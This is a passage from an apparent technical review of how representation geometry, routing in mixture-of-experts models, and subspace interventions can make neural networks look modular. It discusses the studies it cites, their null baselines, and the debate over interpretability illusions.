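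These heads have similar attention patterns, as in the derivation, but they are not copies of each other. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the subspaces the heads read from overlap about as much as random ones would, or slightly less. They suggest that the model may spread the behaviour over several heads because one head is too narrow to copy all the information the model needs. Under the rank limit, two heads with the same pattern can together copy up to $2d_h$ dimensions. The differences from random overlap were small, and Bushnaq and colleagues call this part of the evidence weak.

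In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used a larger model, with 18 layers, to test how much is lost by assuming one head per function. They trained a substitute for an attention layer with 100,000 features, each of which could use any combination of the layer's attention patterns. When they restricted every feature to a single head, the substitute usually needed two to four times as many active features to imitate the layer equally well, and the features were harder to interpret. They present this result as preliminary. It also depends on the substitute, which describes each feature by a single direction, so a function that copies many directions at once appears as many separate features.

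## How the geometry of representations can drive a modularity score

When a network processes a set of inputs, its activations form a cloud of points in a space with one axis per neuron. The distances and angles between these points make up the representation geometry. Every score calculated from activations depends on this geometry to some degree. This can mislead researchers, because a score can change even if the network's mechanism stays the same, and it can be high even if no component does anything distinctive.

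In *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity*, Ostojic and Fusi (2023) distinguish geometry from modularity using a table of activity with a row for each neuron and a column for each experimental condition. Each column is a point in the cloud, and the geometry stays the same if we rotate or rescale the whole cloud. Each row shows how one neuron responds, and Ostojic and Fusi call a layer modular if its neurons fall into clusters with similar responses. Rotating the cloud can create or destroy these clusters.

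### Two features and a rotation

Suppose a layer represents two features, $f_1$ and $f_2$. Only $f_1$ varies in task 1 and only $f_2$ varies in task 2, by the same amount, and the correct output in each task is a copy of its feature. If neuron 1 carries $f_1$ and neuron 2 carries $f_2$, their fractional task variances are +1 and −1, the most selective values possible. Now rotate the activations by an angle $\varphi$:

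$$n_1 = f_1\cos\varphi + f_2\sin\varphi, \qquad n_2 = -f_1\sin\varphi + f_2\cos\varphi$$

The variance of neuron 1 is proportional to $\cos^2\varphi$ in task 1 and to $\sin^2\varphi$ in task 2. Its fractional task variance is therefore $\cos^2\varphi - \sin^2\varphi = \cos 2\varphi$, and that of neuron 2 is $-\cos 2\varphi$. When $\varphi$ is 30 degrees, the two values are +0.5 and −0.5, and when it is 45 degrees, both are 0.

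The network can still do both tasks perfectly, because the next layer can undo the rotation. At 45 degrees it calculates

$$f_1 = \frac{n_1 - n_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad f_2 = \frac{n_1 + n_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Only the alignment between features and neurons has changed, while the outputs, the distances between activation vectors and the number of dimensions are the same.

Ablating neurons gives the same misleading result. Before the rotation, setting neuron 1 to zero removes all of $f_1$ and none of $f_2$. At 45 degrees, the readout for task 1 becomes $(f_1 - f_2)/2$ and the readout for task 2 becomes $(f_2 - f_1)/2$, so each task loses half of its signal. For any angle $\varphi$ up to 45 degrees, ablating neuron 1 removes a share $\cos^2\varphi$ of task 1's signal and $\sin^2\varphi$ of task 2's, and ablating neuron 2 does the reverse. If we measure damage by these shares, the double dissociation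 index is also $\cos 2\varphi$. Selectivity and ablation therefore agree exactly in this example, but both measure the rotation angle. Removing the direction that carries $f_1$, rather than a neuron, would destroy only task 1 at any angle.

### Which rotations a transformer leaves free

We can rotate a representation without changing the network's output if the rest of the network can compensate for the rotation. A nonlinearity that acts on each neuron separately usually prevents this. The ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero. If one neuron holds $f_1 = 1$ and another holds $f_2 = -1$, the ReLU preserves $f_1$. After a 45-degree rotation, the two neurons hold 0 and about −1.41, and the ReLU erases both features. The residual stream has no such nonlinearity, so apart from details of normalisation, we can rotate it in any way as long as we also rotate every matrix that reads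 from it or writes to it. Feed-forward neurons are therefore less arbitrary units than directions in the residual stream.

An attention head's computation depends on its weight matrices only through the products $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$, so mixing the query, key or value dimensions in a way that preserves these products doesn't change what the head computes. A selectivity score for one of a head's 64 value dimensions therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of axes, although the head's complete output does not. Many recent models encode position by rotating pairs of query and key dimensions, which leaves less freedom to mix those dimensions.

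Mixing across heads is more restricted, because each head averages its values with its own attention pattern. Suppose head 1 has pattern $A_1$ and copies a number $u$ from each position, while head 2 has pattern $A_2$ and copies a number $w$. The layer should deliver $A_1u$ and $A_2w$. If we rotate the two values by 45 degrees before the heads average them, head 1 carries $(u+w)/\sqrt{2}$ and head 2 carries $(w-u)/\sqrt{2}$. Undoing the rotation afterwards gives, in place of $A_1u$,

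$$\tfrac{1}{2}A_1(u+w) - \tfrac{1}{2}A_2(w-u) = A_1u + \tfrac{1}{2}(A_1 - A_2)(w-u)$$

The error disappears for all values only if the two attention patterns are identical. A previous-token head and an induction head have different patterns, so the boundary between them is a real feature of the computation. Two previous-token heads can have nearly identical patterns, in which case the boundary between them can be almost as arbitrary as the choice of axes inside one head. The CODEC study's comparison of heads with random groups of dimensions was therefore a useful test of heads as units.

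### Identical experts that look specialised

Mixture-of-experts models, where a router picks a few experts for each token, give the easiest example of a high modularity score without distinctive components. Suppose a layer has four experts with identical weights, and an untrained linear router picks two of them for each token. The router multiplies the token's hidden state $h$ by a random matrix $P$, which gives one score per expert. Suppose the scores on legal text are 0.9, 0.2, −0.3 and −0.7. If the hidden states for recipes point in the opposite direction with the same length, the linear router gives them scores of −0.9, −0.2, 0.3 and 0.7. Legal tokens then go to experts 1 and 2, and recipe tokens go to experts 3 and 4. Counting which experts each domain uses would suggest perfect specialisation, although all four experts compute the same function.

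Two domains can use almost entirely different experts before the router is trained, even if their hidden states are perpendicular rather than opposite. With a random router, the correlation between the scores for two hidden states on average equals the cosine similarity of those states. If the states are perpendicular, the scores are unrelated, and a router that picks 8 of 64 experts for each state will on average pick only one expert for both.

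The separation between legal text and recipes comes entirely from the router, but ablation does not reveal this. Setting the outputs of experts 1 and 2 to zero harms performance on legal text but not on recipes, and doing the same to experts 3 and 4 has the opposite effect. This is a perfect double dissociation, and someone could use it to disable the model's legal abilities. Overwriting expert 1 with a copy of expert 3 would reveal the router's role, because the model would behave exactly as before.

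### Routing and hidden states in five models

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, argue that the geometry of hidden states explains expert specialisation in real models. Their argument starts from a bound on how far the router's scores for two tokens can differ. Let $\Pi$ be the projection that keeps only the $r$ directions in which the hidden states vary most. Then

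$$\lVert Ph_i - Ph_j\rVert \;\le\; \lVert P\Pi\rVert \,\lVert \Pi(h_i - h_j)\rVert \;+\; \lVert P(I-\Pi)(h_i - h_j)\rVert$$

To derive it, they split the difference between the two states into a part inside the main directions and a part outside them. The change in the scores cannot exceed the sum of the changes from the two parts. The factor $\lVert P\Pi\rVert$ is the most by which the router can stretch any vector in the main directions. The last term is small if most of the variation lies in those directions.

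Suppose the last term is negligible, $\lVert P\Pi\rVert$ is 0.5 and two states are 0.2 apart. Their score vectors are then at most 0.1 apart, and the gap between any two experts' scores can differ between the two states by at most $\sqrt{2} \times 0.1$, or about 0.14. In the four-expert example, a gap of 0.5 separates the chosen experts from the others, so both tokens would go to the same pair. If the gap were 0.05, they might go to different pairs. Such near-ties seem to be common further down the ranking. When Wang and colleagues removed the 848 lowest-variance directions out of 2,048, the top-ranked expert mostly stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens.

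Wang and colleagues tested the bound on 16 passages of web text by comparing all pairs of tokens in the middle layer of five pretrained models. Plotting the distance between hidden states against the distance between router scores gave a triangle, because tokens with similar states always had similar scores, while tokens with distant states had either similar or different ones. They then compared 200 longer passages, half from the web and half about mathematics. Passages with similar average states used similar experts in all five models. Pairs with one passage from each dataset tended to have less similar states, which would explain why earlier studies found that different domains used different experts.

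Wang and colleagues call hidden-state similarity "both necessary and sufficient to explain expert usage similarity". The bound supports sufficiency, apart from near-ties. Necessity would mean that only similar states have similar routing. The triangle is a counterexample, and they acknowledge elsewhere that the relationship is many-to-one. Necessity also fails for any linear router that turns 2,048 numbers into 64 scores, because at least 1,984 dimensions have no effect on the scores. Two states can differ greatly in those dimensions and still go to the same experts.

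The bound shows that differences in hidden states are enough to explain differences in routing, but it leaves open whether training has given the experts different jobs. It holds for any linear router, trained or random, and for any set of experts, identical or not. Information about a token's domain can reach the router only through the hidden state, so routing would depend on hidden states even if the experts were perfectly specialised.

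Other results in the paper show more directly that expert usage can change with geometry even when the content doesn't. Repeating a text strengthens a direction that its hidden states share with those of other texts. As Wang and colleagues repeated unrelated texts up to 12 times, the texts' expert usage became more similar, approaching the similarity seen among texts from a single domain.

The training loss can have a comparable effect. Developers often add a term that rewards equal use of all $E$ experts. Wang and colleagues write each hidden state as $h_i = \mu + \xi_i$, where $\mu$ is common to all tokens and the $\xi_i$ average to zero. When the scores are small, the softmax is nearly linear, and the average routing weight of expert $e$ is about

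$$\frac{1}{E} + \frac{(P\mu)_e - \text{mean}(P\mu)}{E}$$

Equal use therefore requires $P\mu$ to be the same for every expert, in which case $\mu$ no longer influences the choice between them. If two domains share a large $\mu$ and otherwise differ only slightly, an untrained router will send both to nearly the same experts, while a balanced one will route by the small difference. Measured specialisation would then rise even if the experts remained identical. In gpt-oss-20b, which had such a loss term, the router suppressed the shared direction. Trinity-Mini, trained without the term, showed no sign of this, but the two models also used different optimisers.

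Expert usage was also a poor guide to what a text is about. Wang and colleagues ran solutions to 30 competition mathematics questions, written by 60 different models, through three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they listed the most-used experts that together handled 80% of the routing. They measured the overlap between two solutions as the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on either. Solutions to the same question by different models overlapped by about 60%, similar to the overlap between solutions to different questions by the same model. Two attempts by one model at the same question overlapped considerably more. Routing evidently depends at least as much on how a solution is written as on the problem it solves.

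The choice of text can also make an ablation's results misleading. In the last two layers of gpt-oss-20b, Wang and colleagues kept only the 12 of 32 experts that were most active on a single handwritten paragraph. The loss rose by less than 10% on prompts about four different topics, but much more when the text also included answers. Testing only on prompts would therefore have led to the false conclusion that the model didn't need the other 20 experts.

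### Whether the experts compute different things

Liu (2026), in *Geometric Asymmetry in MoE Specialization*, examined the experts rather than the router. An expert's Jacobian is a matrix showing how much each of the expert's outputs changes when each input changes slightly. Liu averaged each expert's Jacobian over a dataset and calculated the cosine similarity between the averages, which would be 1 for identical experts. The similarity was between 0.03 and 0.09 in Mistral's 8×7B model, depending on the layer and dataset, and at most 0.001 in Qwen1.5-MoE.

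The experts in these models are therefore not copies of each other. But two unrelated random matrices also have a cosine similarity near zero, so untrained experts would give the same result. Low similarity rules out the four-expert example as a description of these models, but it doesn't show that each expert has a useful function of its own.

Liu also compared the hidden states that the router sends to each expert. For every expert, Liu found the five directions that account for most of the variation in these states, then calculated the five angles $\theta_m$ between the subspaces of two experts and combined them into a distance:

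$$d = \sqrt{\theta_1^2 + \dots + \theta_5^2}$$

The maximum distance is about 3.51, when all five angles are 90 degrees. The average distances were between 2.1 and 2.7. Two subspaces that share two directions and are otherwise perpendicular are 2.72 apart, and two that share three are 2.22 apart. The experts' inputs therefore overlap substantially, even though their Jacobians do not. Some of the overlap may come from the method, because Liu multiplies each hidden state by its routing weight, so a direction common to all tokens can become a main source of variation for every expert.

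This distance depends heavily on the router. In a small three-layer model, it averaged 2.46 when the router sent each token to a few experts and 0.48 when it sent every token to every expert with some weight. The second figure is low partly by definition, because experts that receive nearly the same inputs must have nearly the same input subspace.

*Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (Tian, Xu and Li, 2026) divides the distance between experts by a baseline, which is the distance between one expert's overall subspace and the subspaces of small neighbourhoods among its tokens. The ratio was between 0.78 and 1.06 across six models, so the inputs of two experts differed about as much as the inputs of one expert varied internally.

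Tian and colleagues then tested whether the router's choices nevertheless suit the token. For each token, they measured how much of its hidden state lay outside the combined subspaces of the chosen experts. An equally large set of other experts with similar workloads always left more unexplained, by a median factor of 1.28. Individual experts were harder to judge because a token's experts overlap and each one can explain only what the others have left. The team added experts in order of router score and recorded what share of the remainder each one explained. A chosen lower-ranked expert did worse than one from a different set in all 39 comparisons, but it did better in all 39 when the team kept the preceding experts fixed and exchanged only the candidate.

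The figures for DeepSeek-MoE show how the reversal arises. With the actual preceding experts in place, the expert the router chose explained 2.6 percentage points more of the remainder than the best expert it had not chosen. With other preceding experts, its lead would have been 8.4 points. The lead was smaller with the actual experts because they had already covered much of what either candidate could add, and more of what the chosen one could add. When a comparison changes both the candidate and the preceding experts, this overlap makes the router's choice look poor.

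However, neither result rules out identical experts, because Tian and colleagues fitted each expert's subspace to the tokens the router had sent to it. In the four-expert example, expert 1's subspace would describe legal text, and new legal tokens would fit it better than they would fit expert 3's. The router's choices would look excellent even if any other choice would work equally well.

Their measurements of prediction loss avoid this problem. In nine combinations of model and layer, they kept the routing fixed and replaced either the top-ranked expert or all the lower-ranked ones. Replacing the top-ranked expert raised the loss more in seven cases, and replacing the others raised it more in two. If the experts were identical, neither replacement would raise the loss. Adding the lower-ranked experts one at a time improved prediction in 24 of 39 cases, and the other 15 were inconclusive.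 The experts therefore compute different things that affect the model's predictions, even though their inputs overlap.

The kinds of images routed to an expert can also differ from the kinds it responds to most strongly. *Beyond Routing* (Tangtartharakul and Storrs, 2026) trained image models with 4, 8 or 16 experts, then bypassed the router and showed every image to every expert. One expert that had seemed to prefer deer turned out to prefer grainy textures. In a four-expert model, the router sent one expert images related to animals, earth and food, but that expert responded most strongly to fine-grained and spiky patterns. Yet all four experts separated the image categories about equally well and had very similar representation geometry. They may have inherited this geometry from the early layers, which supply input to all of them. Neither similar geometry nor different routing is therefore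 enough to show whether experts have the same function.

### Input dimensionality and initial weights

Geometry can also cause real modules to form. In *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2024) trained networks with one hidden layer to classify stimuli by rules that differ between two contexts. A shopper, for example, might choose ripe bananas to eat today and unripe ones to eat next week. No weighted sum of ripeness and context gives the right answer in both cases, so the hidden layer must combine the two nonlinearly. One way is to use different neurons in each context.

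Whether the networks developed separate groups of hidden neurons for the two contexts depended on their inputs. When each feature had its own direction in the input, many hidden neurons were active in one context and nearly silent in the other, whether the network had learned one rule per context or ten. When each input dimension stood for a particular combination of features instead, no such groups appeared. These high-dimensional inputs already allow a weighted sum to give the right answer, so the hidden layer does not have to separate the contexts.

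With enough tasks, however, the networks with high-dimensional inputs did use a separate subspace for each context. Johnston and Fusi call this implicit modularity, a rotated version of explicit modularity, in which the contexts use separate neurons. A neuron-level score could therefore rate an explicitly modular network as modular and an implicitly modular one as not, even though both keep the contexts separate. A later abstract, *When and why modular representations emerge* (Johnston and Fusi, 2026), adds that modular representations speed up the learning of related tasks, while non-modular ones help with unrelated tasks.

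*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) presents a theory of networks that keep activity non-negative and use as little energy as possible. Under this theory, two sources of information get separate neurons if the combinations of their values in the data are spread widely enough, even if the sources are correlated.

The rotation example suggests why. Suppose $f_1$ and $f_2$ vary independently and evenly between 0 and 1. On separate neurons, their average squared activity adds up to 0.67. After a 45-degree rotation, neuron 2 would carry $(f_2 - f_1)/\sqrt{2}$, which can be as low as −0.71. Keeping it non-negative requires a constant offset of 0.71, which raises the total to 1.17. If $f_1$ were never large while $f_2$ was small, a smaller offset would be enough and mixing would add less activity. The same network could then have selective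 neurons on one dataset and mixed ones on another.

The scale of the initial weights can have a similar influence. In *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* (2022), Flesch, Juechems and colleagues trained networks to judge an image by its horizontal position in one task and its vertical position in the other. Networks with large initial weights learned up to ten times faster and left their hidden layer close to its random starting point, which is called lazy learning. Networks with small initial weights reorganised the hidden layer, which is called rich learning. Nine dimensions accounted for 95% of the hidden layer's variance after lazy learning, compared with six after rich learning.

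After rich learning, up to about 60% of hidden neurons responded in only one of the two tasks. Removing the neurons specific to one task impaired that task and spared the other. After lazy learning, the same kind of removal showed no such separation. Flesch and colleagues trace the difference to the weights from the inputs that signal the task. In rich networks, a neuron that receives a positive signal in one task tends to receive a negative signal in the other, where the ReLU then silences it. These groups of neurons count as modules under ablation, but whether they form depends on the initial weights as well as on the tasks.

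Dimensionality also changes the selectivity expected by chance. Suppose two tasks use perpendicular subspaces, and we rotate the activations of a large layer at random. If each task varies along a single direction, the average absolute fractional task variance is $2/\pi$, or about 0.64. If each task varies equally along ten directions, the average falls to about 0.25 because every neuron receives a more even mixture of the two tasks. A network that compresses its representations can therefore appear more specialised without aligning its task directions with individual neurons. This effect cannot explain the result of Flesch and colleagues, since even with one direction per task, only about 9% of neurons would have a selectivity beyond ±0.99 after a random rotation.

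Built-in modules may also be hard to detect from geometry. In *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?*, Korte, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) compared a recurrent network made of two isolated modules with an undivided one. Each network learned to place six plants on a dial according to a rule, then learned a second set of plants with the same, a slightly different or a very different rule, and finally returned to the first set. *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* (Korte, Adriano and colleagues, 2026) gives the sizes as two modules of 25 neurons or one network of 50, and reports training with five scales of initial weights on 305 sequences of trials.

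With large initial weights, the modular and undivided networks had similar geometry. With small initial weights, the modular network's subspaces moved further apart as the rules became less alike. The undivided network showed this pattern more weakly and also suffered more interference from the second task. The modules' wiring kept the maximum Q of 0.5 throughout, so the change in geometry did not reflect a change in structural modularity. Korte and colleagues caution that the weight scale also affects how training proceeds, so dimensionality may not be the cause.

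The angles between subspaces are hard to interpret. Each module receives the inputs of only one task, so the two tasks should vary the activity of different neurons and the angle should always be 90 degrees. The overlap may arise because Korte and colleagues grouped the hidden states by a feature stored with each stimulus rather than directly by task. The interference measurements do not depend on this grouping.

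### Matching the null baseline to the explanation

A null baseline should preserve the geometry that might explain a modularity score and remove the specialisation the score is meant to detect, so the right baseline depends on which geometric property is suspected of producing the score.

| Geometric explanation | Null baseline or control |
|---|---|
| Features line up with neurons by chance | The same activations after random rotations |
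| A clustering algorithm has divided a continuous spread of neurons | A single cloud of points without clusters |
| Any variable would split the activity in the same way | The separation produced by other variables |
| Domains already form clusters in the hidden states | An untrained router on the same hidden states |
| Experts receive different inputs but compute the same thing | The same inputs for every expert, or exchanged experts with fixed routing |
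| The layout of the inputs or the initial weights produced the modules | Networks matched in input geometry and weight scale |

Random rotations preserve every distance between activation vectors, so any drop in selectivity must come from the loss of alignment with neurons. But a ReLU layer can score higher than its rotated versions even before training, because it silences different neurons for different inputs, so the untrained network should be scored too. To test for clusters of neurons, Ostojic and Fusi recommend comparing the neurons' responses with a single cloud that spreads equally in all directions. A single stretched cloud would also differ from this baseline, so a difference alone does not show that the neurons form separate groups.

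Johnston and Fusi built a baseline into their measure of implicit modularity. They compare how much the direction representing a feature changes between contexts with how much the direction representing context changes when the feature does. In an unstructured representation, changing any variable changes the directions representing the others, so the score is zero even though the contexts occupy different subspaces. The score is positive only if context separates the activity more than other variables do.

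For routing, the untrained router should use the trained model's hidden states and distribute tokens over the experts about as evenly as the trained router does. Otherwise, a difference in how evenly tokens are distributed could be mistaken for a difference in specialisation. If the trained router separates domains no better than this baseline, clustering in the hidden states is enough to explain the separation. If it separates them better, training has shaped the routing, but the experts could still be identical.

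We can test whether experts differ by exchanging them. Rotating the activations can't test this, because if we rotate the hidden states and the router together, every token goes to the same experts as before. At the neuron level, a score no higher than that of randomly rotated activations shows that the neurons are poor units for describing the layer. The functions may still occupy separate subspaces, which only a search for better axes could find.

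## Looking for modules in subspaces instead of heads and neurons

Saha and colleagues searched for better axes in recurrent networks, image models and language models. They multiply a layer's activations $h$ by a learned matrix $Q$ and split the new coordinates into three blocks:

$$Qh = (z_A,\; z_B,\; z_{\text{rest}})$$

Each of the first two blocks should serve one function. The third holds whatever else the layer represents, which would otherwise end up in one of the first two.

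### Three levels of separation

The result depends on which matrices $Q$ can be. At the strictest level, $Q$ can only reorder the neurons, so each block is a set of whole neurons. At the next level, $Q$ can be any rotation, so the blocks are perpendicular subspaces. At the loosest level, $Q$ can be any invertible matrix with a limited condition number, so the subspaces need not be perpendicular. The condition number is the ratio of the most to the least that the matrix stretches any vector. Each level includes the one before it, because a reordering is a special case of a rotation, and a rotation is an invertible matrix with a condition number of 1.

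The last two levels differ when two functions use directions that are not perpendicular. Suppose a layer writes feature $f_1$ along one direction and $f_2$ along another 60 degrees away, and the next layer recovers both exactly. A rotation can align one axis with the direction of $f_1$, but the second axis must then be perpendicular to the first. Removing that second axis sets the readout of $f_2$ to zero, but it also changes the readout of $f_1$ to $f_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}f_2$. A general linear map can give each feature its own coordinate, so $f_2$ can be removed without changing $f_1$.

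Gradient descent cannot search reorderings directly, because a neuron is either in a block or not. Saha and colleagues therefore train a table of positive numbers in which every row and every column adds up to one, and round it to the nearest true reordering after training. For the other two levels, they train unconstrained numbers and convert them into a valid matrix at every step.

For the recurrent networks, the map is trained so that a simple readout can produce the right answers for task A from block A alone, and for task B from block B alone. Every 100 rounds of training, the procedure also estimates how selectively the blocks affect the two tasks, and it keeps the best version. The final map is therefore chosen partly on a measure close to the one used to score it, although the final test uses new trials.

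### Results in recurrent networks

The main experiment used networks of 256 neurons trained on 11 cognitive tasks, modelled on those of Yang and colleagues. In one of the two tested tasks, the network responds in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in the other it reports which of two stimuli is stronger. The experimenters set one block to zero at every time step, converted the result back to neuron activities and let the network continue. The table gives the double dissociation index (DDI) for networks with softplus neurons, whose output is always positive, and networks with tanh neurons, whose output lies between −1 and 1.

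| How the blocks were chosen | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons ranked by fractional task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Learned reordering of neurons | 0.59 to 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, the two functions look clearly separable at the level of subspaces, but not at the level of neurons. The average absolute fractional task variance of its neurons was 0.39, and 30% of them were beyond ±0.5. If each task used four equally strong directions, perpendicular to those of the other task, a random rotation would give an average of 0.375 and put 31% of neurons beyond ±0.5. The measured figures are therefore what we would expect from separate subspaces that are not aligned with the neuron axes, although other arrangements could produce them too. The softplus network's average of 0.74 is too high for randomly rotated perpendicular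 subspaces, which give at most 0.64.

The tanh network's score of 0.47 is better than it looks. Even a perfect separation would score only about 0.8, because a network that answered in a random direction would be counted right 20% of the time. However, 0.47 is the best result across all the subspace sizes and condition-number limits that Saha and colleagues tried.

In a second experiment, ten tanh networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour, along with a signal indicating which to report. Reordering and rotation gave an index near zero at every subspace size from 2 to 50, while linear maps with 15-dimensional subspaces reached 0.28. The table shows average accuracy in per cent after removing each block of a linear map.

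| Block removed | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2 | 87.2 |
| Motion | 50.8 | 83.6 |
| Colour | 84.6 | 55.8 |
| The rest | 72.4 | 72.0 |

Guessing gives 50% on these two-way choices, so removing the motion block left the networks close to chance on the motion task. If we express each drop as a share of the accuracy above chance, the DDI rises from 0.28 to about 0.75. But the separation is incomplete. Removing the remaining dimensions reduced accuracy above chance by about 40% on both tasks, so both also depend on something they share. The DDI doesn't measure this because it compares only the first two blocks.

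These networks also show that finding information in a direction does not prove that the network depends on that direction. A standard regression method found a single axis that explained 77% of the variance in motion strength, and a similar axis for colour, but removing either axis changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

### Results for images and sentences

For image and language models, Saha and colleagues trained $Q$ on pairs that share one property and differ in another. They repainted 800 photographs in 800 artistic styles, then trained one block to place images with the same content close together and the other to do the same for images with the same style. For sentences, they trained one block on paraphrases and the other on sentences with the same grammar but different words, which a language model had written.

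To test the blocks, they took a new image or sentence, found its nearest neighbours within one block, and checked whether these shared the right property. The scores below use only the single nearest neighbour. A score of 0 means that both blocks retrieve the property equally well, and 1 means that only the intended block does. The image model is Swin-B, a vision transformer, and the language model is Pythia-410M.

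| Matrix | Content | Style | Syntax | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Rotation | 0.14 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Linear map | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.66 |

The pattern resembles that of the tanh networks, but the separation is uneven. A content score of 0.31 means the style block still finds an image with the same content 69% as often as the content block does. The separation is clearer over the 99 nearest neighbours, where the content block has 5.3 times as many content matches as the style block. Most other image models gave similar results, except the ResNet family of convolutional networks, where even linear maps barely separated the two properties. In the language models, shared vocabulary may explain part of the score for meaning, because paraphrases often repeat words.

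Saha and colleagues did not ablate any part of the image and language models, although the paper's abstract describes these functions as dissociating under ablation. They name ablating these models as a next step. The retrieval results show that a linear map can sort the information in a layer, but not whether the model uses the sorted parts separately.

### Could the map create the separation?

A flexible enough map may produce separate blocks whether or not the network has separate functions. Suppose we can read two properties from the activations as weighted sums, with weight vectors $r_1$ and $r_2$. Unless one vector is a multiple of the other, we can make them the first two rows of $Q$ and fill in the remaining rows. The two properties then have separate coordinates, regardless of how the network uses them.

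The limit on the condition number hardly prevents this, because a condition number of about 14 is enough even if $r_1$ and $r_2$ have a cosine similarity of 0.99. Some of the maps for images had condition numbers of around 10,000, which would allow weight vectors about 0.01 degrees apart.

Ablation is a stronger test than retrieval because the network itself has to respond selectively. As a control, Saha and colleagues tested their recurrent networks on pairs of tasks that share a computation, such as comparing two stimuli with and without a delay. The best dissociation index across all settings was 0.05, so fitting a linear map does not guarantee a dissociation. This is good evidence because the expected result was known in advance.

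The other two controls are weaker. Random maps with the same stretch factors as the learned maps had an average index of 0.0009, compared with 0.26 for the learned maps. But a random 15-dimensional subspace of a 256-dimensional space contains only about 6% of the squared length of any given direction, so removing it would do little damage in any network. Maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.010, which shows that a high index requires the correct answers. However, shuffling also removes the information a flexible map would need to find the two properties in a network without modules.

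The image controls have the same gap. Shuffling the content and style labels reduced Swin-B's scores to near zero. In another control, Saha and colleagues tried to separate two properties that cannot be independent, the exact content of a digit image and which digit it shows. The identity block retrieved the digit's identity less well than the content block did, so the method did not produce a false separation. The content scores for this map and for a separately trained content–style map are identical to four decimal places, which may be a reporting error.

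These controls don't include an untrained network with the correct labels. If its activations separated content from style equally well, the separation would come from the images and the fitted map rather than from anything the model had learned. The language results also lack a shuffled-label control.

### Interventions through dormant pathways

Even when an intervention on a subspace has the predicted effect, the network may not normally use that subspace. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen when researchers patch a single direction. For a direction $v$ of length one, they replace the part of the activation $h$ that lies along $v$ with the corresponding part of $h'$, the activation on another prompt:

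$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v\cdot h' - v\cdot h)\,v$$

The patch changes the output only if the two prompts differ along $v$ and later layers respond to changes along $v$. But a different part of $v$ can meet each condition. One part may be disconnected, meaning it varies between prompts but affects nothing later. The other may be dormant, meaning it could affect later layers but does not normally vary. Patching along their sum uses the variation in the disconnected part to activate the dormant one.

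Their smallest example has three hidden neurons with activities $(x, 0, x)$ and the output $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. Neuron 1 is disconnected, neuron 2 is dormant, and neuron 3 carries the signal. If we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, the activities become $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output is 5, exactly as it would be for an input of 5, even though the patch leaves neuron 3 unchanged.

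Ablation can mislead us in the same way. Removing the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the activities to $(x/2, -x/2, x)$, so the output is $-x + x = 0$. The function therefore appears to be stored in that direction, but the network never used the direction for it, and removing neuron 1 or neuron 2 alone does not change the output. The controls of Saha and colleagues do not rule out this kind of effect.

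Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 on the "Mary and John" task. They measured how much a patch reduces the model's preference for the right name, where 100% means the preference disappears. Replacing all the hidden activations of the feed-forward layer in layer 8 had an effect of −8%, so the preference grew slightly. Replacing them along only a single learned direction had an effect of 46.7%. This fell to 13.5% after they removed the part of the direction that is disconnected from the layer's output. Such directions should be easy to find, because at least 2,304 of the layer's 3,072 hidden dimensions are disconnected in this way.

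They still accept some subspace interventions. They regard a direction in the residual stream after the same layer as a faithful representation of the relevant signal. Intervening on this direction had an effect of 140.7%, and earlier work on the model's heads had already shown that the signal passes through this point.

### The reply and a later explanation

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these effects illusions. They argue that activations naturally vary in disconnected directions, and that a faithful description of a representation can include that variation. They also test neuron 3, which carries the signal in the three-neuron network, by removing the disconnected part. Only 20% of the neuron's effect remains, so the test would wrongly reject it.

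The effect is 20% because removing the disconnected part shortens the vector, and Wu and colleagues patch with the shortened vector. If we restore its length to one, as Makelov and colleagues did, the effect is 100%. But the misleading direction also scores 100% with the restored length, and 40% with the shortened one, so the test fails in this network either way. The network has a single output, so only one direction in the hidden layer is fully connected to it, and removing the disconnected part turns every candidate into that direction. The test is more informative in GPT-2, whose feed-forward layer has up to 768 output dimensions.

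Wu and colleagues also point out that the direction in GPT-2's feed-forward layer changed the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component can matter without changing the prediction by itself. Comparing the direction with the whole layer is more important for modularity. If replacing the activations along the direction passes on the signal but replacing all of the layer's activations does not, the direction is poor evidence of a module the model normally uses.

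Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn this comparison into a general check. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between two activation vectors and $w$ the gradient of the output, meaning how strongly it responds to a small change in each dimension. For small changes, patching along a direction $d$ of length one has the effect

$$e(d) = (d\cdot w)(d\cdot\Delta)$$

The effects of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to $w\cdot\Delta$, the effect of replacing the whole state. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the combined effect of the others has the opposite sign. With $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$, replacing the whole state has an effect of 1. The direction halfway between the two vectors has an effect of 1.207, and the direction perpendicular to it has an effect of −0.207. If $w$ is $(0, 1)$ instead, replacing the whole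 state has no effect, but the direction halfway between the two vectors still has an effect of 0.5.

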